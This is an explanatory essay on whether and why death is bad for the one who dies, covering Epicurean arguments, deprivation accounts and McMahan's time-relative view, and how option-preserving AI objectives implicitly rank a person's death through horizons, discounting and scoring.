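# Why death is bad for the one who dies: lost goods, psychological ties, and lost options in AI objectives

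## What it means to say that death is bad for someone

The harm of death is a problem in the philosophy of value about whether death is bad for the person who dies and, if so, why. The Greek philosopher Epicurus, writing around 300 BC, held that it is not. The modern debate dates from 1970, when Thomas Nagel replied that death can be bad for us because of the good life it takes away. Philosophers call the claim that death is at least sometimes bad for the one who dies the harm thesis. Its defenders disagree mostly about how bad a given death is, and for some questions, such as how much worse it is to die at 20 than at 80, this disagreement matters more than the one with Epicurus.

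Some researchers now propose AI systems whose only aim is to keep people's options open. Such a system can run without any theory of death, but its formulas still rank a person's death against everything else that might happen to them. Whoever writes the formulas therefore takes a side, perhaps without noticing, in the old debate about why death is bad for the person who dies.

### Dying, death and being dead

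Part of the difficulty is that "death" is ambiguous. Rosenbaum (1986), in *How to Be Dead and Not Care*, a defence of Epicurus, distinguishes three meanings. Dying is a process that happens while the person is alive and that the person can feel. Death in the narrow sense is the moment someone becomes dead, and it may take no time. Being dead comes after that moment and is not part of the person's life.

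All sides agree that dying can be bad for the person who dies, since it can hurt. The Epicurean argument starts from the fact that the dead feel nothing, and Rosenbaum says explicitly that its conclusion is about being dead, not about painful dying. Nagel (1970) does not think being dead is a bad state either, and writes in *Death* that what is objectionable is "the loss of life, rather than the state of being dead". Bach had more of the good of being alive than Schubert did, because he lived longer, but it would be absurd to say that Shakespeare has suffered more death than Proust because he has been dead longer. Epicurus and Nagel still disagree about whether the ending of a life can be bad for a person because of the life that would have followed. From here on, "death" means that ending.

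Both sides also take death to be permanent, with no conscious survival. Whether the person stops existing is a little less settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reports that Fred Feldman, for one, thinks people can go on existing for a while as corpses. This makes little difference here, because a corpse doesn't enjoy or suffer anything.

A person's mind can end before their body dies. If the upper brain dies and the brain stem survives, the body may live on for years in a persistent vegetative state. To test which of the two endings we care about, Nagel compares dying now with falling into a coma now and dying twenty years later without ever waking. Nagel thinks almost everyone would be indifferent between them. If that is right, the loss occurs when consciousness ends for good, even if the body dies later.

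### Harm to the one who dies, and other harms

The harm thesis is that death is bad *for* the one who dies. The dispute over it is about well-being, or welfare, which is what is good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from other kinds of value. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people it helps, but it remains an open question whether giving it was good for the giver.

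The survivors' grief, though real, is therefore a separate matter from whether death is bad for the person who dies. The philosopher Shelly Kagan distinguishes the survivors' loss from the victim's with two stories, which a commenter quotes under the LessWrong post *oh mainstream philosophy*. In the first, your closest friend leaves on a spaceship for a hundred years. Radio contact fails permanently twenty minutes after launch, and you will be long dead when the ship returns. In the second, the ship explodes twenty-five minutes into the flight and kills everyone on board instantly. You lose your friend's company in both stories, but Kagan judges the explosion worse, and the natural explanation is that it is bad for your friend.

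The stories isolate the question well but do not settle it. An Epicurean can grant that the explosion would upset you more, and reply that if you are upset for your friend's sake, you are already assuming the harm thesis.

How wrong it is to kill someone is also a separate question from how bad death is for them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin remarked that most people think it as heinous to murder a depressed and friendless man in his eighties as to murder anyone younger or better liked. Karhu, in *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong*, quotes the remark and disputes the principle behind it, which Jeff McMahan calls the Equal Wrongness Thesis. The thesis holds that the wrongness of killing a person does not depend on the harm to the victim, or on the victim's age, intelligence or popularity. If it is true, a theory on which the old man loses much less than a student would implies nothing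 about whether it is less wrong to kill him. Even if it is false, the wrong may still depend on things besides the loss, such as the victim's refusal. An Epicurean can therefore condemn murder on grounds other than harm to the dead. Ernest Partridge made a similar distinction about acts done after someone has died. He thought we can wrong the dead but cannot harm them.

### Good in itself and good through its effects

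Something is intrinsically good or bad for a person if it is good or bad in itself, and extrinsically good or bad if it is so because of what it leads to or prevents. Pain is the standard example of something intrinsically bad. Watching a stranger break an arm can be bad for you only extrinsically, such as by making you miserable.

An event can be good or bad for someone because of what it prevents as well as what it causes. Sedation before surgery is good for a patient because it prevents agony, even if it brings no pleasure of its own. Sedation just before a daughter's wedding is bad for the same person, even though it causes no pain, because they miss the joy they would have felt. Both cases draw on Nagel's point about deprivation. The harm thesis depends on the second kind, because if a painless death is bad for someone, it must be bad in the way sedation before the wedding is.

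To weigh such effects, we need a total. A person's welfare level over a period is positive when the things that are good for them in themselves outweigh the bad during that time, and negative when the reverse is true. Their lifetime welfare level is the total over their whole life. For example, using invented numbers, suppose filling a cavity today causes you 2 units of pain. If you wait, the tooth causes 1 unit of pain a week for twenty weeks, and then you have the filling anyway, for another 2. The filling is bad for you today but good for you overall, since it leaves your lifetime welfare level 20 units higher than waiting would.

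Having a welfare level of zero is different from having no welfare level. A person in dreamless sleep might be at zero, because they can fare well or badly but are doing neither, whereas a shoe has no welfare level. Welfare can also fall below zero, since someone in terrible agony that will never end may have a life that is worse for them than no life. And if David Velleman is right that a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that gets worse, even when both contain the same amounts of good and bad, then adding up those amounts doesn't fully measure how good a life is.

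What goes into the total depends on the theory of welfare, and there are three main kinds. Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good for us in itself and pain the only thing bad. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true, even if the person never finds out. Objective list theorists name several goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that improve a life even apart from the pleasure or satisfaction they bring. Some include autonomy, which is living by one's own reflective choices. Epicurus's argument relies on his hedonism. A father who dies in his sleep feels no pain, but if he wanted above all to see his daughter through school, a desire theorist can say that his death was bad for him.

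### What an AI objective is

An AI objective is a rule that scores states of the world, and the system chooses actions that lead to high scores. A state is a description of the world at one moment, in as much detail as the system's model contains, such as who is where, what is working, and who is ill.

Researchers differ over what the rule should reward. Many assistive systems try to guess a person's goal and then help with it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed instead increasing the person's ability to control their environment, so that the system need not know the goal. They measure this ability by empowerment, roughly how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. *Empowerment* (2013) presents it as a way to quantify an agent's options. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, score states by a related quantity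 they call human power. A person who can attain any one of eight goals with certainty, whichever they choose, has three bits of it, because 2³ = 8.

Most objectives add up scores over time, and two settings control the sum. The horizon is the number of future steps included. The discount factor is a number below 1 that makes each step count for less than the one before. A planning system that advises on an operation might score each day of a patient's life 3 for good health, 2 for illness and 1 for recovery from surgery. In this example, the next five days score 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 with the operation and 2 each without it.

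| How the system adds up the days | Operation | No operation |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of five days, no discount | 11 | 10 |
| Horizon of two days, no discount | 2 | 4 |
| Horizon of five days, discount factor 0.9 | 8.49 | 8.19 |
| Horizon of five days, discount factor 0.5 | 2.81 | 3.88 |

The advice changes from row to row, although the patient's prospects stay the same. A heavy discount works much like a short horizon, so researchers often treat a discount factor close to 1 as a long horizon. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) does this when it proves that, under certain assumptions, a system that maximizes a form of human empowerment also guarantees people a minimum average level of success at whatever they are trying to do. The guarantee holds only when the horizon is long enough.

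Now suppose that the patient skips the operation and dies at the end of the second day. The first two days score 2 each, and the designer has to decide how to treat the other three. Scoring them 0 gives a total of 4, far below the 10 for living on with the illness. Leaving them out and averaging the remaining days gives 2 a day, the same as living on with the illness, so the death does not lower the score. With a horizon of two days, the death does not lower the score under either rule, because it falls outside the period being scored. Leaving death out of the count therefore affects the ranking just as giving it a score does.

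Published objectives have the same feature. Heitzig and Potham's formulas contain no separate term for a person's death or injury. Harm enters the formulas as a later loss of power. If the system could give someone the means to hurt themselves, it weighs the power they would gain now against the power they might lose later.

### Four views and where they part

On the Epicurean view, being dead is neither good nor bad for the person who has died, because nothing can be bad for someone who can never experience it.

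Deprivation accounts hold that death is bad because, and to the extent that, it deprives a person of good life. The simplest of these, the life comparative account, measures the loss as the lifetime welfare the person would have had minus the lifetime welfare they did have.

McMahan's time-relative interest account is also a deprivation account, but it gives a lost good less weight the weaker the psychological ties are between the person now and the person who would have enjoyed it. "Interest" here means a stake, as in an interest in a business. Philosophers call the ties psychological connectedness. McMahan's essay *Introduction: Utilitarianism and Interests* gives examples such as the tie between an experience and the later memory of it, the tie between a desire and its later satisfaction, and a belief or character trait that lasts.

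According to the option-loss account, death is bad because it removes all of a person's future options. Few philosophers defend the view under this or a similar name, but it is implicit in AI objectives that reward empowerment.

These views differ on whether the dead should get a score of zero, like the sleeper, or no score at all, like the shoe. They also differ on whether death can ever be better for someone than living on. On deprivation accounts, it is better whenever the life ahead would have been bad enough. It is harder to tell that a life is bad by counting options, since a person in agony may still have many.

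Another dispute is about how the badness of death depends on age. Nearly everyone thinks Keats, who died at 25, lost more than Tolstoy, who died at 82. Newborns are a harder case, because they have the most life to lose but the weakest psychological ties to the adults they would have become. The last dispute is over whether a person who dies loses the life they would actually have led or the whole range of lives open to them, including those they would never have chosen.

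## The Epicurean case that death is no harm to the dead

In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus tells a follower to get used to the belief that death is nothing to us. He argues that good and evil require awareness, which death ends. He also argues that death and the person it is supposed to harm never exist at the same time, because we stop existing when death comes.

Neither remark is a complete argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplies the missing steps, which come down to these:

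1. Only experiences are good or bad for us in themselves: pleasant ones are good and painful ones bad.
2. Something is good or bad for us through its effects only if it makes us have something that is good or bad for us in itself.
3. Being dead is not an experience, and it gives the dead person no experiences.
4. Whatever is good or bad for us is so either in itself or through its effects.
5. So being dead is neither good nor bad for the person who is dead.

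Premise 3 is hard to deny if death is the end of consciousness, and premise 4 only rules out any other way of being good or bad. The dispute is therefore about premises 1 and 2. Premise 2 is more contentious than it looks. It lets a broken arm count as bad because the break causes pain, but it gives no weight to an event whose only effect is to prevent something good.

If someone dies in their sleep, the argument implies that neither the dying nor the being dead was bad for them at all.

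Epicurus also wanted to cure the fear of death. Walter Glannon treats the argument against this fear as subsidiary to the one above, on which it rests. It also needs the premise that if something doesn't trouble us when it arrives, we have no reason to be troubled by it in advance. Someone could reject this premise and still agree that death is no harm.

### The requirement that a person can experience the harm

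Many philosophers reject hedonism, so a defender of Epicurus should avoid relying on it. Rosenbaum argues without it that a state of affairs can be bad for you only if you can experience it at some time, and that you can experience only what begins before your death. Your being dead does not begin before your death, so he concludes that it is not bad for you.

Rosenbaum holds that you experience a state of affairs only if it can affect you causally, though you need not notice it. A person who unknowingly absorbs a little radiation has, in one sense of the word, experienced it. On this reading, you can experience only what begins before your death, because effects come after their causes.

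Rosenbaum supports the experience requirement with cases. Suppose an orchestra plays a Mozart symphony atrociously, and one person in the hall is permanently deaf. The performance isn't bad for that person, and Rosenbaum thinks this is because they can't experience it. The dead can't experience anything, so nothing is bad for them either.

Rosenbaum's Mozart case supports less than he needs. A bad performance is bad only because of how it sounds, so it does no harm to someone who hears nothing. Those who think death is bad are worried about missing good things, so the comparable case is a superb performance that a music lover misses because they have just gone deaf. Rosenbaum can agree that this is bad for the music lover, who is alive and can feel the effects. But the Mozart case gives no reason to think that missing the music is bad only because the music lover can feel the effects.

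McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life*, separates three principles that are easy to confuse. He tests them on the case of a man on holiday on a remote island. On Friday, the man's life's work collapses back home. The news will not reach the island until Monday, and on Sunday a shark kills him.

| Principle | An event is bad for you only if... | Was the collapse bad for the man? | Can death be bad for you? |
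|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow experience requirement | you experience it as bad | No | No |
| Wide experience requirement | it makes some difference to your conscious experience | No | Yes, because it ends your experience |
| Existence requirement | you exist when the misfortune occurs | Yes | No |

The wide requirement doesn't help Epicurus, although it is probably what many people mean when they say that what you don't know can't hurt you. The narrow requirement does help him, but it implies that the man on the island suffered no misfortune. This leaves the existence requirement, which McMahan takes to be the real basis of the Epicurean argument. To test it, he moves the collapse to just after the shark attack. The requirement then implies that the man suffered no misfortune, though he would have suffered a terrible one had the collapse come shortly before. McMahan finds it hard to believe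 that the timing matters so much to a man who would never have heard the news either way.

### Harms that nobody feels

Nagel had already attacked the idea that a harm must be felt. Suppose a man's friends betray him and despise him behind his back, but treat him politely to his face and are never found out. If, as hedonists hold, only unpleasant experiences are bad for us, nothing bad has happened to him. Many people will find this incredible, and Nagel also argues against it. Discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy, he says, because it is bad to be betrayed. Hedonists have to say that betrayal is bad because discovering it would make us unhappy, which leaves it unclear why the discovery should make us unhappy.

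This is a good argument against premise 1, but it doesn't defeat Rosenbaum's version, which requires only that the man could have found out, as he could have. *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?* by Cyr reports that John Martin Fischer therefore changed the story. In Fischer's story, the friends employ White, who watches the victim and would stop any news of the betrayal from reaching him. The victim can't find out, yet the betrayal still seems bad for him.

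Rosenbaum could answer that "can" has two senses. White blocks the news but leaves the victim able to suffer, whereas a dead person has lost that ability. The answer seems fair, but it changes the experience requirement. It now requires only that a living subject be there to be harmed, which is very close to the existence requirement.

Nagel's most extreme case is an intelligent adult whose brain injury reduces him to the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian meets all his needs, and he doesn't mind his state. We pity him anyway, and Nagel thinks the person we pity is the adult he was, who can no longer appreciate what he has lost. Martha Nussbaum replied that the case has force partly because the damaged person still exists and is plausibly the same person as the adult. To avoid this problem, critics of Epicurus turn to events after death. Nagel imagines that after an author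 dies, everyone comes to believe his brother wrote his books. Nussbaum later conceded something to such cases. She thinks it plausible that Virgil's life of striving would have had a different significance if someone had burned the *Aeneid* when he died.

Convinced Epicureans will say that none of this matters to Virgil. Fischer calls the result a dialectical stalemate. If an example of harm includes a survivor, the Epicurean can reply that death leaves no survivor, and if it doesn't, the Epicurean can deny that it involves harm, just as they deny that death does. But the Epicurean's position is somewhat weaker, because it relies on a general principle, and the ordinary cases that support that principle, such as the Mozart performance, fit rival principles just as well. McMahan asks what authority the existence requirement has to overturn something as compelling as the belief that death can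 be bad for the person who dies. To do that, the requirement would need more support than Rosenbaum gives it.

### Thwarted desires and prevented goods

Desire theories of welfare provide another way to reject premise 1. On these theories, your life can go worse when a desire goes unfulfilled without your noticing, and death leaves many desires unfulfilled.

In *De Rerum Natura* (translated in 1916), the Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, replies that mourners list what the dead man has lost, such as his house, his wife and the children who ran to kiss him. They forget to add that he no longer wants any of these things. Ernest Partridge turned a similar thought into the principle that thwarting a desire harms you only if you still have the desire at the time. Derek Parfit answered that this is true of only some desires. You may want ice cream tonight only if you still feel like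 it then, but few parents want their children to thrive only for as long as the parents go on wanting it.

Premise 2 is weaker than premise 1, because even a hedonist can reject it. A sedative that makes a parent miss a daughter's wedding is bad because it prevents joy, which is good by Epicurus's own standard. Replying that the dead don't long for what they miss doesn't answer this objection, because the sedated parent doesn't long for anything either.

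Rosenbaum is willing to call death a loss, but he thinks it too unlike the losses that are plainly bad for people. When creditors take your business, you continue to exist without it and can feel its absence, but the dead no longer exist to feel any absence. He is right that death is an unusual loss, but the objection from sedation doesn't depend on anyone feeling an absence. Suppose the parent wakes, has forgotten the whole engagement, and never learns that there was a wedding. They missed the same joy, and missing it seems just as bad for them.

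A better reply can draw on Epicurus's own account of pleasure. He does weigh the future, since he advises us to pass up pleasures that bring greater troubles later. But by pleasure he means freedom from bodily pain and mental trouble, and he says that someone who has reached this state doesn't need to look for anything missing. Perhaps more time adds nothing to such a life, just as more food does nothing for a person who has eaten enough. Death would then prevent no good. The reply is consistent, but it applies only to people who have already reached that state, and not to an anxious twenty-year-old who dies in her sleep having missed nearly all of it.

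### The argument that no rival explains the harm

Other modern Epicureans challenge their opponents. Cushing, in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, demands that anyone who thinks death is bad say who is harmed, what the harm is and when it happens. The question of when is difficult enough to need separate treatment.

Rubio (2021), in *Death's Shadow Lightened*, focuses more on the size of the harm. We let surgeons cut out our organs to gain a few years, and states keep the death penalty for the worst crimes. A critic of Epicurus therefore has to find a harm large enough to justify treating death this way, not just something slightly bad that goes along with dying. The usual candidate is the good life that death prevents. Rubio points out that this is an opportunity cost, the same kind of cost you incur by going to a free art exhibition when you could have paid for a concert.

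Rubio then compares several misfortunes. In one, an epidemic kills everyone in a village so remote that nobody misses them. In another, a team of card players with a 90 per cent chance of winning millions from a casino is unlucky, and its members go on to lead middling lives. In a third, a pension fund makes a bad investment and cuts its payments by a fifteenth. Rubio stipulates that the victims in each case lose the same total amount of good. If we could prevent only one of these, we would save the village. So, Rubio argues, a loss of future good can't be what makes death so terrible, and no other kind of badness explains this either.

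The pension case is the easiest to answer. Suppose 100 villagers lose 30 units of welfare each and 30,000 pensioners lose a tenth of a unit each. Each group loses 3,000 units in total, but many people think a large loss to one person matters more than tiny losses spread over many. That view is compatible with any account of what makes death bad. The card players' case is harder to answer because each of them loses a lot.

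But the comparison counts against the Epicurean too. Rubio's epidemic affects only the villagers, so if it is the worst of these events, the most likely reason is that something terrible happened to them. An Epicurean has to say that nothing bad happened to them apart from the illness. The case is better evidence that deprivation accounts miss part of death's harm than that death does no harm. Rubio's conclusion is also milder than Epicurus's, since he says the harm of death is either ordinary or non-existent.

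Olson (2013), in *The Epicurean View of Death*, doubts that Epicureans can undermine our loathing of death. He distinguishes several Epicurean views and finds that some would do nothing to undermine it. The claim that being dead doesn't hurt is presumably one of these, since Nagel accepts it and still objects to death. Olson argues that the other views could be true only if nothing at all were bad.

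### Why an Epicurean would avoid a painless death

A textbook chapter, also called *Don't Fear the Reaper*, states bluntly that, on the Epicurean view, if you are going into surgery and will very probably die painlessly under the anaesthetic, this is not bad for you and you have nothing to fear. This raises the question of why an Epicurean would choose a safer anaesthetic.

Epicurus doesn't want his followers to be careless about life. He says the wise person neither rejects life nor fears its end, and he mocks people who say it would be best never to have been born, asking why they don't leave life. He also compares choosing a life to choosing food, where a sensible person takes the most pleasant portion and not merely the largest. This comparison supports preferring a good short life to a poor long one, but leaves open whether to prefer a good long life to an equally good short one.

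An Epicurean can still have some reasons to stay alive. Bernard Williams distinguished desires that depend on our being alive from desires that don't. A woman who wants to die may still want food and clothing for as long as she lives, but these desires give her no reason to go on living. A father who wants his daughter to have a good start in life wants this whether or not he is there, and it gives him a reason to survive, because he can then help her. So an Epicurean father can buy a smoke alarm for his daughter's sake. A man with no family or unfinished work would need some other reason to stay alive.

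Suppose a patient can choose between two anaesthetics. One leaves him sore for a day, which lowers his welfare by 1 unit. The other causes no soreness but carries a 10 per cent risk of painless death, and he has 1,000 units of good life ahead of him. On a deprivation account, the risk is an expected loss of 100 units, so he should accept the soreness. Few people could accept a strict Epicurean's advice, which is that, as far as his own good is concerned, the patient should take the risk because the soreness is bad for him and death is not.

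McMahan offers the Epicurean what he calls the reconciliation strategy, on which going on living can be good for you even if death would not have been bad for you. It would be wrong to create a child whose life would be utterly miserable, and the most plausible explanation is that this would be bad for the child. But if coming into existence can be bad for someone, it can also be good for someone, since the person exists to benefit from it. The same goes for staying alive. If you might have died five years ago and your life since has been worth living, it was good for you to go on, and you were there to enjoy it.

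An Epicurean might object that this makes no sense, since if living on is good for you, the alternative must be worse for you. McMahan replies that this is true when you exist in both outcomes, but that there is no reason to extend it to cases where you exist in only one. If he is right, the Epicurean can tell the patient to accept the soreness because doing so gives the patient a better chance of something good. Hershenov similarly argues that death is not a harm, even though more life is usually good, it is prudent to stay alive, and killing the innocent is very evil (quoted by Don, a member of an Epicurean forum, in *That article I mentioned at the on line Wednesday 8/17 meeting*, 2022).

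The strategy preserves common sense but gives up most of what Epicurus wanted. McMahan calls death on this view "quasi-impersonally" bad, meaning that it excludes something that would have been good for the person who dies, though it isn't bad *for* that person. He thinks this is enough to make the fear of death rational. It also leaves the two sides little to disagree about in practice, because an Epicurean who gives full weight to the value of living on will make the same choices as someone who thinks death is a deprivation. McMahan himself adopts the strategy only as a fallback. One reason to hesitate is that it makes a death bad in the same way as the failure to create a happy person, and most people think a death is much worse.

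### Lucretius and the time before birth

Lucretius adds an argument that doesn't depend on any theory of welfare. He says that we felt no distress when the armies of Carthage threatened Rome, because we were not yet born, and that nothing will distress us once we are dead. He describes the time before our birth as a mirror of the time after our death, and sees nothing horrible in it. In Cyr's version of the argument, not existing before birth isn't bad for us, and not existing after death isn't relevantly different, so death isn't bad for us either.

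This argument shows that being dead is not a nasty condition, but Nagel never thought it was. Rosenbaum presses a more troubling version against him, about lost years. A woman who lived from 1950 to 2010 could have had twenty more years by dying in 2030 or by being born in 1930. If the extra years would have been equally good, her lifetime welfare would have been the same either way. So if missing the later years was bad for her, missing the earlier ones should have been just as bad.

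Fred Feldman suggests that we stop trying to excuse our attitude to late birth and regard it as a bad thing. This is less strange than it sounds, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, most people who were fated to die tomorrow would rather have a thousand glorious years behind them than fifty. Cyr can't believe that his own late birth was bad for him, and he is surely in the majority. Still, Feldman's answer shows that the symmetry between late birth and early death supports Epicurus only if we are surer that late birth is harmless than that early death is harmful.

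Nagel himself replies that the woman could not have been born in 1930, because anyone born then would have been someone else, so her late birth deprived her of nothing. Rosenbaum objects that if the time of our birth is essential to who we are, the time of our death should be too. This objection is too quick, since Nagel has a reason for treating birth and death differently. One person's life could have gone in different ways from the same beginning, but two lives with different beginnings belong to different people even if they end alike.

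Embryo freezing damages Nagel's reply. A clinic might thaw the same embryo in 1950 or in 1980, and it is hard to see why the two dates must produce different people. Nagel had doubts himself, which he illustrated with a thought experiment from Robert Nozick. Suppose people grow from spores that have existed for ages, each spore hatches within a century of its natural end, and we then learn to hatch spores thousands of years early. You could now regret having hatched so late, but Nagel thinks this regret would not feel like our attitude to death. He concluded that his account was missing something.

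Frederik Kaufman tries to repair it with two senses of "person". A "thin" person is whatever makes you the same individual over time, such as a brain or a soul. A "thick" person is the self you know, with your memories and character. The thawed embryo might be the same thin person in 1950 as in 1980, but it would grow up among different people and become a different thick person. So your thick self could gain years by dying later, but not by being born earlier. Kaufman's argument requires that we care only about what our thick selves miss, which seems false. A child who gets no education suffers a serious loss, even though a good education would have made her a very different thick person.

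Parfit observed that we prefer our pains to be in the past and our pleasures to be in the future. Anthony Brueckner and Fischer give an example in which you wake up in a hospital testing a drug that causes an hour of intense pleasure and then amnesia. You don't know whether you took it yesterday or will take it tomorrow, and you hope you will take it tomorrow. Death takes away future pleasures, which we care about, whereas late birth took away pleasures that would now be in the past.

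This is a convincing explanation of why late birth doesn't upset us. Whether it answers Lucretius depends on whether the preference is rational, and critics including Feldman and Jens Johansson raised similar worries. Fischer and Brueckner now say the preference is rational, but a determined Epicurean will deny it. Parfit himself thought the preference unfortunate, because without it we could take more comfort in our past pleasures as death approached.

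The reply that holds up best appeals to our projects and not just our pleasures, since we can't make plans for our past. If you are bringing up a child or writing a book, more years ahead would let you carry on, while extra years before your birth would have gone into other projects. Preferring future years is then no odder than wanting to finish what you have started. Frances Kamm adds that we do not want our lives to be all over with. Being born late doesn't bring anything to an end, so it can't be bad in this way.

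Kamm's point is a problem for deprivation accounts. The woman who lived from 1950 to 2010 missed as much good before her birth as after her death, and her lifetime welfare level is the same whichever loss we consider. If death is bad partly because it means that everything is over, then a comparison of lifetime totals leaves out part of why it is bad.

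## Deprivation accounts and the life that would have followed

Kamm objects that lifetime totals leave something out, so it matters which totals deprivation accounts compare. These accounts all start from Nagel's point that death is bad because of what it takes away. In *How Bad Is Death?*, Bradley (2020) thinks this might count as the received view.

### The life comparative formula

Fred Feldman made the idea exact in 1991 by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone. As Bergstrom (2014) reports, Feldman takes the value of a world for a person to be everything good for that person in it minus everything bad for that person in it. Ben Bradley's 2009 book contains a similar principle. Luper (2009), in *Well-being and Death*, a review named after the book, explains that for Bradley an event is bad for someone to the extent that the actual world is worse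 for them than the closest world in which the event does not happen. Applied to death, this gives the life comparative account:

*Loss = the lifetime welfare the person would have had if they had not died then − the lifetime welfare they did have*

The same rule applies to any event, from a missed concert to a death, so Rubio could call the loss an ordinary opportunity cost.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the rule with Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Had she lived, she would have prospered for 25 years and then suffered for five. Suppose that each good year is worth 8 units of welfare and each bad one −4, and that her first 25 years totaled 150. Living on would have added 25 × 8 = 200 and subtracted 5 × 4 = 20, bringing her lifetime welfare to 330, so her death deprived her of 180 units. If the signs were reversed, so that she faced 25 years at −8 and then five at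 +4, living on would have reduced her total to −30, and her death would have spared her a loss of 180. An early death can therefore be a heavy loss or a benefit, depending on the years it prevents.

Hilda's first 25 years appear on both sides of the subtraction and cancel out. Bradley points out that, as a result, how bad a death is need not depend on how good the life before it was.

The value of the earlier years no longer cancels out of the comparison if death changes what those years were worth. McMahan thinks it can, because an early death makes earlier sacrifices pointless, and he quotes Michael Lockwood's comparison with bridges that end in mid-air. Suppose Hilda spent five dull years training for a career she never started, and each of those years would have been worth 2 units more if the career had followed. This adds 10 units to her loss, bringing it to 190. An account that compares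 whole lives can count this waste, which partly answers Kamm's worry, but it still gives no weight to the mere fact that Hilda's life is over.

The formula doesn't specify why a good year is worth 8, so hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists can all use it. Bradley is a hedonist, but his principle about which worlds to compare doesn't depend on hedonism. People with different theories of welfare can still disagree about how bad a particular death is. Suppose Hilda's prosperous years would have been happy only because nobody told her that her husband despised her. A hedonist would still put her loss at 180, while someone who counts real affection among the goods of life would put it lower. They would disagree about how good those years would have been, but they would calculate the loss with the same subtraction.

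Nagel also seems to count being conscious as a good. He says that perception, desire, activity and thought are widely regarded as great benefits in themselves, though they make misery possible as well as happiness. Mosakas (2025), in *Life Extension and the Badness of Death*, distinguishes this version from the typical one, which counts only the particular goods that the lost years would have contained. If simply being conscious were worth 1 unit a year, Hilda's loss in the first case would be 210, and in the second her death would spare her only 150. Mosakas prefers the typical version, because a life in which the good does not outweigh the bad seems to him no better than not existing. The choice between the two versions matters most for lives that are barely worth living or barely not worth living.

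### Choosing the life to compare

The difficult part of the formula is "if they had not died then". Nagel observed that a person's future seems open-ended from the inside. We can imagine anyone living on indefinitely, so death at any age takes away a good with no fixed limit. But if everyone's loss is unlimited, it is hard to explain why dying at 30 is worse than dying at 80. Nagel still thought that Keats lost more than Tolstoy, though he admitted that this is not true in the sense mathematicians use to compare infinite quantities.

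McMahan adds that we can imagine terrible futures as easily as good ones, so imagined lives are no more reason to call a death bad than good. He proposes comparing a death with what would in fact have happened otherwise. Someone who escapes one death will die of something else within a limited time, so the loss is finite, and usually larger for the young. If several futures were causally possible, McMahan suggests weighting each good by its probability. For example, a patient with even chances of living two more years or twenty, at 8 units of good a year, would lose 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 160 = 88 units by dying now.

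"If he had not died" can mean many things. McMahan imagines Mort, whose cancer causes a haemorrhage that kills him at 30. Without the haemorrhage, Mort would have had a few more days, perhaps in agony, so he lost little by dying, and his death may even have been good for him. Without the cancer, he might have had fifty good years, so he lost a great deal. Each comparison is right for some purposes. Doctors deciding whether to prevent the haemorrhage should ask how Mort would fare afterwards with his cancer. But McMahan thinks there should also be one general answer that we can use to decide how much to pity Mort for having died.

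### Deaths with a second cause waiting

The choice of comparison matters most when something else would soon have killed the person anyway. In another of McMahan's cases, a bus kills both Joe, who is 29 and a half, and Schmoe, who has just turned 30. The autopsy shows that Joe had a symptomless disease that would have killed him within two months. Joe therefore seems to have lost two months at most, while Schmoe lost decades. In support, McMahan argues that if you knew about the disease and could save only one of them from the bus, it would be better to save Schmoe, because he has more to lose.

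The same reasoning seems to fail for a cavalry officer in the charge of the Light Brigade. Ivan shoots and kills him, but if Ivan had missed, Boris would have shot him seconds later. The closest possible world in which Ivan's bullet does not kill the officer may well be one in which it grazes him and Boris's bullet then kills him. On that reasoning, the officer lost only a few seconds of life, which few people would accept. Ekendahl (2012) raises the same problem with Charles XII of Sweden and a second bullet, and notes that Feldman, Bradley and McMahan have all discussed similar cases.

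McMahan's 1988 solution was to imagine away the whole chain of causes behind a death, not just the immediate cause, such as a bullet. The chain, which he calls the transitive cause, runs from the immediate cause back to the cause of that cause, and so on. We then consider what would have happened without the chain, or anything that could not have happened without it, if the laws of nature stayed the same. Removing the chain behind Ivan's shot also removes the battle and the Crimean War, so Boris is no longer a threat either, but removing the chain behind the bus accident still leaves Joe with his disease.

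| Who dies, and of what | Life left if only the immediate cause had failed | Life left without the whole chain of causes |
|---|---|---|
| Schmoe (bus) | Decades | Decades |
| Joe (bus, with a fatal disease) | Two months at most | Two months at most |
| The officer (Ivan's bullet) | A few seconds | Decades |
| Mort (haemorrhage from cancer) | A few days | Decades |

The right-hand column matches what most people would think about these deaths, but the method requires us to distinguish the causes of a death from the conditions that merely made it possible. The war has to count as a cause of the officer's death, while Ivan's birth and the oxygen he breathed count only as conditions. McMahan doesn't analyze the difference and relies on our intuitive sense of it. It is also unclear how far back to trace the causes, since the causes of a war have earlier causes. If we remove them all, we may change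 so much history that the officer is never born.

In one of McMahan's cases, the person who died certainly could not have existed without the cause of her death. Genette dies of an incurable genetic condition, and anyone born without it would have been someone else. McMahan outlines three replies without choosing between them. We could accept that her death was no misfortune, because she had the longest life she could have had. We could judge her loss by the life of her closest counterpart, a very similar person without the condition. Or we could imagine that something suppressed the effects of the condition, even if this breaks the laws of nature. The last reply is the most natural, since it is presumably what Genette would have hoped for, but it abandons McMahan's rule that the laws of nature stay the same.

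Joe's case is also less settled than the table suggests. If the disease had killed him two months later, everyone would have called it a tragedy for such a young man, so his mother might ask how an even earlier death can be less bad. McMahan replies that Joe did suffer a terrible misfortune, but that it was the loss of his whole future, for which the bus and the disease are jointly responsible. Gerry, who has a heart attack in extreme old age, would also have died soon of something else. McMahan accepts that Gerry suffers a misfortune too, because ageing and disease deprive us all of good years. We pity Gerry less because he has had a fair share of life, and how much pity is appropriate depends on what a person could reasonably expect. Travis Timmerman, in *Your death might be the worst thing ever to happen to you* (2020), similarly denies that we should lament our deaths exactly to the extent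 that they are bad for us, and suggests that one of our attitudes to death should depend on when we can reasonably expect to die.

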